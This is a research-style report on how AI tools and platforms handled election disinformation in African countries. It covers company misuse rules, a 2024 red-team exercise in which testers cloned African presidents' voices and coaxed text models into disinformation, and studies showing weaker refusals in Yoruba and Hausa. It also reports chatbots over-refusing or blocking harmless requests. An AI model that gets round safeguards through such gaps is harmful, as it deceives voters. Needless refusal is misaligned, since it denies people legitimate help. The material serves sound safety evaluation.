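Meta, Google and Microsoft pledged their support to INEC in October 2026, according to *Meta, Google, Microsoft to support INEC in tackling false claims* (Suleiman, 2026). TikTok announced its Nigerian election measures on 16 November. These include educational videos that the fact-checkers at DUBAWA will supply for an Election Centre developed with INEC, according to allAfrica. The videos may help people recognise suspicious clips, but they don't improve TikTok's ability to detect such clips in Igbo.

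INEC attended a forum in Abuja in October that Google, Microsoft and TikTok supported. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Microsoft committed to loading the final list of candidates into its systems to restrict misleading AI images of them. In its outcome document, the forum urged platforms to label AI political content, strengthen moderation in Nigerian languages and respond quickly to impersonation. The published account describes these as recommendations and does not report that any platform accepted them. INEC also proposed a coalition against election disinformation made up of media organisations, fact-checkers, civil society groups and telecommunications operators. The proposed coalition does not include platforms, although only they can remove posts from their own services.

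INEC could ask each platform how many reviewers it has for Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, how quickly it answers official complaints, and how many complaints it upholds in each language. Without those numbers, Nigerians will not be able to tell whether the companies kept their promises.

Better AI detection would also miss many ordinary fakes. In November, Africa Check examined a front page from a supposed newspaper called "The Daily Tribune", which said President Tinubu had promised petrol at 200 naira a litre if he won again. Africa Check found no evidence that the newspaper existed or that he had made the promise, allAfrica reports. A fact-checker's rating on Facebook would help against such a page, provided Meta keeps paying for the programme.

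## How AI companies' misuse rules worked for African politics and languages

Platforms deal with fakes after someone posts them, but the companies whose software makes the fakes can act earlier by refusing requests or closing customers' accounts. Several large AI companies banned election misuse in 2024, and their published rules made no exception for African countries. Enforcement was weaker there, partly because AI systems had less information about African politicians and elections, whatever language people used. Safeguards also worked less well in African languages, even on the same subject.

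### Four layers of protection

A company can act against election misuse at four points. The first is its misuse policy, which sets out what customers may not do. The policy deters customers who care about the rules and gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't block anything by itself.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of such requests with suitable refusals and rewarding it for declining similar ones. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* that developers build and test these methods almost exclusively in English and other languages with plenty of data. A model may therefore fail to recognize that a harmful request in Hausa is similar to the English examples it learned from.

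Filters are separate programs that check the customer's request, the model's output or both. The simplest look for listed words, such as a candidate's name, so they don't protect politicians who aren't on the list. More advanced filters, called guardian models, classify a text much as platforms' classifiers assess a post.

Monitoring can detect misuse that only becomes apparent across many requests, such as a long series of requests for comments praising a party, each of which looks harmless on its own. It allowed OpenAI to ban the operators in Rwanda and Ghana. But an operator may already have posted the material by the time the company notices.

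Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A person who runs such a model on their own computer avoids the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

### What the companies prohibit

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits customers from using its products for campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). The company defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The batches of comments praising Rwanda's ruling party would clearly break this rule. The word "scaled" seems to leave room for help with a single speech.

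OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* allows images for illustration and social commentary, but the ban on election interference applies even to cartoon-style pictures. The image of Julius Malema crying over his party's result would probably be acceptable, but a cartoon giving the wrong voting date would not. Midjourney, an image generator, has a shorter rule, "Do not generate images for political campaigns", quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*, a page in a third-party archive of company terms.

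Before the November 2024 US election, Anthropic (2024) described a ban on using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to generate misinformation about candidates and election laws. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) announced a similar ban on campaigning with its voice tools and barred customers from using them "to mimic the voices of political candidates and elected government officials". That wording covers the presidents of Ghana and Nigeria, but arguably not a military ruler such as Ibrahim Traoré, who was neither elected nor a candidate.

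ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), last updated on 9 October, also applies to people who use its technology through a reseller or another company's app, so it can cover someone who makes a fake without ever visiting ElevenLabs' website.

ElevenLabs' technical protection was at first much narrower than its written rules. According to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*, the company had a list of "no-go" voices in early 2024 that covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and the United Kingdom. The company intended to add other languages and elections. If the list was still that short when South Africans voted in May, it did not cover Cyril Ramaphosa's voice, even though the written rules did.

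### A test of the tools in November 2024

The best-known test of these safeguards on African politics took place in Johannesburg on 4 November 2024, though most participants joined online. Allen and Nehring ran it for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. The participants were journalists, researchers and students without expertise in AI, and most had worked on disinformation in Africa. In a session of one to two hours, they tried prepared requests and then their own, compared what they had seen and wrote reports.

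Participants' text tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and the Chinese model Qwen, and their image tools included DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, Flux and Midjourney. ElevenLabs is the only audio tool that Allen and Nehring list.

The clearest result came from the voice tools, which blocked attempts to clone the voices of Donald Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, but let participants clone those of several African heads of state and use them to produce false and misleading statements.

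Participants could also get every text model to produce material usable for disinformation about African elections or politicians, although the models rejected the most direct requests. The Chinese models were the most permissive. DALL-E blocked some direct requests for recognisable African politicians, but participants found ways around this. Allen and Nehring concluded that most protections were filters based on lists of names, and that these filters recognised American and leading European politicians much better than African ones.

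The voice tools also failed to block the voices of German government members, which complicates the idea that companies protected the West and neglected Africa. The tools seem to have protected a short list of very famous politicians and left out almost everyone else. African presidents were less protected than Trump, but perhaps no less protected than a German minister. In both cases, the remedy would be to add candidates' voices to the list before each election.

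Allen and Nehring state that the experiment was limited and not representative. They don't report the number of participants, how many attempts each tool blocked or which versions people used. Participants used their existing subscriptions, so two people testing "ChatGPT" may have used different models. Allen and Nehring also began the experiment suspecting, from their own use of the tools, that election safeguards worked only for the United States and a few global figures. Participants who knew this may have tried harder with African names.

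The date probably also sharpened the contrast, because Americans voted the next day and companies had the most reason to protect Trump's voice then. Even so, a few successful clones of presidents are enough to show that protection was incomplete. The forged recordings of Mahamudu Bawumia and John Mahama appeared in Ghana four weeks later.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the voice test. A repeat would cost little, and before Nigeria's January vote it would be most useful if it covered Bola Tinubu, Peter Obi and Atiku Abubakar. Tests may be lacking partly because no institution is responsible for running them. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute and that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose an African institute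 and a set of tests in more than 25 African languages.

Later studies of text models partly revise the 2024 picture. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with harmful and harmless requests about situations in African countries, including political manipulation. Among the models scored on their replies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did best, with 98.8 out of 100 for safe handling of requests in English. The study has no matching requests about Western politics, so it can't show that the gap has closed, but a model with a score that high can't be missing many African cases. The result doesn't cover voice tools, which rely on different protections.

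### Safeguards in African languages

The three studies most relevant to language date from October 2026. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an election campaign. The researchers wrote or adapted 400 openly harmful requests about Nigeria, a quarter of them concerning political manipulation, such as false claims about elections or politicians. They put each request to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers scored a sample of the replies. Because the subject was the same in all three languages, the differences reflect language rather than knowledge of Nigeria.

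| Replies to requests for political manipulation, six models | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 40% | 32% | 12% |
| Reply was harmful | 29% | 27% | 17% |
| Model understood the request | 76% | 62% | 38% |

The models refused far less often in Yoruba, yet they also produced less harmful material, because many replies (last row) only repeated the question or gave a stock greeting. Such replies don't count as refusals, but they don't help a propagandist either. With about 180 replies in each column, the difference between English and Pidgin could easily be due to chance, but the drop in refusals in Yoruba is too large for that.

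The danger is greatest when a model understands a language well enough to help but not well enough to recognise harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini fit this description most closely. Across all types of request, it refused 47% in English and 1% in Yoruba, while its harmful replies rose from 18% to 41%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful replies to 6%, so a model can understand Yoruba well and still have good safeguards.

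The comprehension scores need some caution. GPT-4o Mini was scored as understanding 72% of requests in Yoruba but only 50% in English, which is hard to believe. The annotators may have counted many of its English refusals as failures to understand. This would have had little effect on the Yoruba score, since the model hardly ever refused in Yoruba. Most of the six models date from 2024, so the study is a better guide to the tools available in that year's campaigns than to the newest ones.

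Lemofouet and colleagues found a more extreme case in Hausa. They gave 500 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. By the usual measure, it refused all of them. But 96% of those refusals were in poor Hausa, and the model often failed to engage with the request. A company looking only at the refusal rate would conclude that the model was safer in Hausa than most models are in English. Gemini, another AI model, did all the scoring, so the percentages are less certain than Anyanwu and colleagues' human ratings.

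Newer and larger models do much better. Azime and colleagues tested models on requests in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, and on English translations of the same requests. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the models, averaged over the ten languages.

| Model | Safe handling, English | Safe handling, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
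|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The score gap between English and African languages is about two points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model can score low by helping with something harmful, but also by handling harmless requests badly or giving replies that make no sense. GPT-5.6 Luna's score may be slightly too high because another OpenAI model did the scoring. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the scorer's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, so the broad pattern is probably right.

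Filters are also less accurate in African languages. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models conversations that either followed or broke a set of rules, in English and ten African languages. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The best model built for filtering, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 97 in English. It scored 85 when the conversations were in African languages and the rules stayed in English, and 78 when the rules were translated as well. A company would normally keep its rules in English, so the drop from 97 to 85 is the more realistic one. Llama Guard 3, an older filter with fixed categories, scored 50 even in English.

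Filters can also block too much. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 as a scorer, it blocked the task for 3% of harmless requests in English and 11% of those in African languages. A fact-checker who asks a chatbot to analyse a Hausa message could run into the same problem.

Better training data can reduce these gaps, even in small models. Azime and colleagues used their data to train a small filter that performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. Training a model to refuse fluently is harder. Lemofouet and colleagues trained Qwen on 10,000 Hausa examples. They rated 45% of its refusals to harmful requests as medium or high quality, but it wrongly refused about a quarter of harmless requests.

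### How accurately chatbots answered voters

Voters who use a chatbot in good faith may get wrong answers. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that supports democratic institutions, and its Ghanaian partner DAI-Africa tested four chatbots for *Bots on Ballots* between 11 and 17 November 2024, about three weeks before Ghana's vote. Testers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini 11 questions about registration, voting and results, each in English, Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga.

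Of the chatbots' responses, 24% were correct, 11% were partly correct, 46% were wrong and 19% were refusals. ChatGPT answered eight of the 11 questions correctly in English and two in Akan, and no chatbot answered any correctly in Ga. Since the questions were identical, ChatGPT evidently had most of the information but didn't give it to people who asked in Akan or Ga.

Claude's results don't fit this pattern. It answered nine questions correctly in both Akan and Dagbani but only six in English. Democracy Reporting International asked each question once, and a chatbot can give a different answer the next time, so a difference of three questions may be luck. The much larger fall in ChatGPT's score is harder to attribute to luck.

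Senegal's results suggest a lack of knowledge instead. Before the parliamentary election of 17 November 2024, AfricTivistes, a network of African digital activists, asked five chatbots 14 questions in French and Wolof. AfricTivistes' *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions* reports that 21% of the answers were fully correct. In French, 41% were partly or completely wrong, compared with 47% in Wolof, a difference of about four answers out of 70 in each language. French has plenty of training data, so the chatbots' main weakness was what they knew about Senegal.

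The type of election probably explains much of the contrast. Ghana votes on 7 December every four years, and many English web pages describe the process. Senegal's president had dissolved parliament only two months earlier, and AfricTivistes' *Bots do lie* reports that none of the chatbots had incorporated recent political developments. Current information might have closed most of the gap in French, even with no improvement in the chatbots' language skills.

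Gemini was the most cautious. It declined 73% of the questions in Ghana and 93% in Senegal, where it usually directed people to reliable sources. Both organisations prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, and it is the better choice for a question such as where to vote. But every answer Gemini gave in Ghana was wrong or partly wrong, so its block on election questions failed in the cases where it was most needed.

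Chatbots also often give wrong answers about elections outside Africa. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The study used different questions and scoring, so this figure can't be compared directly with the African ones, but it shows that newer chatbots still make factual errors even about well-documented elections.

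Nobody knows how many Ghanaians or Senegalese asked a chatbot about voting, and Democracy Reporting International had only anecdotal evidence about which chatbots Ghanaians use. For the 2027 elections, Nigeria's electoral commission, INEC, is reviewing a chatbot called AskINEC that would answer only from approved documents, which should help with missing knowledge. The first version would be in English, with Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin planned for later, so at first it would not help voters who need those languages.

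### Which cases the two gaps explain

Most of the known AI fakes and posts were in English, so weak safeguards in African languages can explain few of them. Poor recognition of African politicians is a more plausible cause, especially for cloned voices.

| Case | Language | Could poor knowledge of African politics explain it? | Could weak safeguards in African languages explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
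| Biden sanctions video, South Africa 2024 | English | Hardly, since the app offered Biden's voice on a menu | No |
| Bawumia and Mahama recordings, Ghana 2024 | English, probably for both | Yes, if the makers used a tool with a list of protected voices | No |
| Empowering Ghana, 2024 | English | Perhaps | No |
| Pro-Kagame posts, Rwanda 2024 | Mostly English, also French and Kinyarwanda | Perhaps | Only for the Kinyarwanda posts |
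| Atiku Abubakar recording, Nigeria 2023 | English | Only if AI cloned the voices | No |

The Biden video was made with Parrot AI, a tool for imitating celebrities, so neither stricter rules at OpenAI or ElevenLabs nor a better list of African politicians would have made a difference.

In the Rwandan and Ghanaian text operations, the models may have complied mainly because the requests looked ordinary. A short comment about the benefits of a government programme is normal political speech, and a model that knew who Paul Kagame was might still have written it. The Kenyan operator still got tweets from Claude in 2026, when models knew far more. Closer monitoring of customers who repeatedly request the same kind of comment would have done more to stop such operations than improving the models' knowledge or language skills.

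Allen and Nehring compared politicians, and Anyanwu and colleagues compared languages, but no published study appears to have done both at once. Such a study would make the same request about an African and a Western politician, in English and in an African language. A difference between the politicians in English would show missing knowledge, and a difference between the languages for the same politician would show weak safeguards.

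Weak safeguards in African languages could matter more in Nigeria's coming election than in 2024. According to a report cited in TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it's unprepared*, tools that write convincing Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin are now widely available, but fact-checking is still mostly in English, as is nearly all of INEC's monitoring.

The test scores support this warning for the strongest models but not for the small ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86 for the quality of its African-language replies, while none of the downloadable models in the table reached 50. For now, a propagandist who wants fluent Hausa text will probably have to use a company's own service, where staff can see the requests and close the account. Companies will lose some of this control as downloadable models improve.
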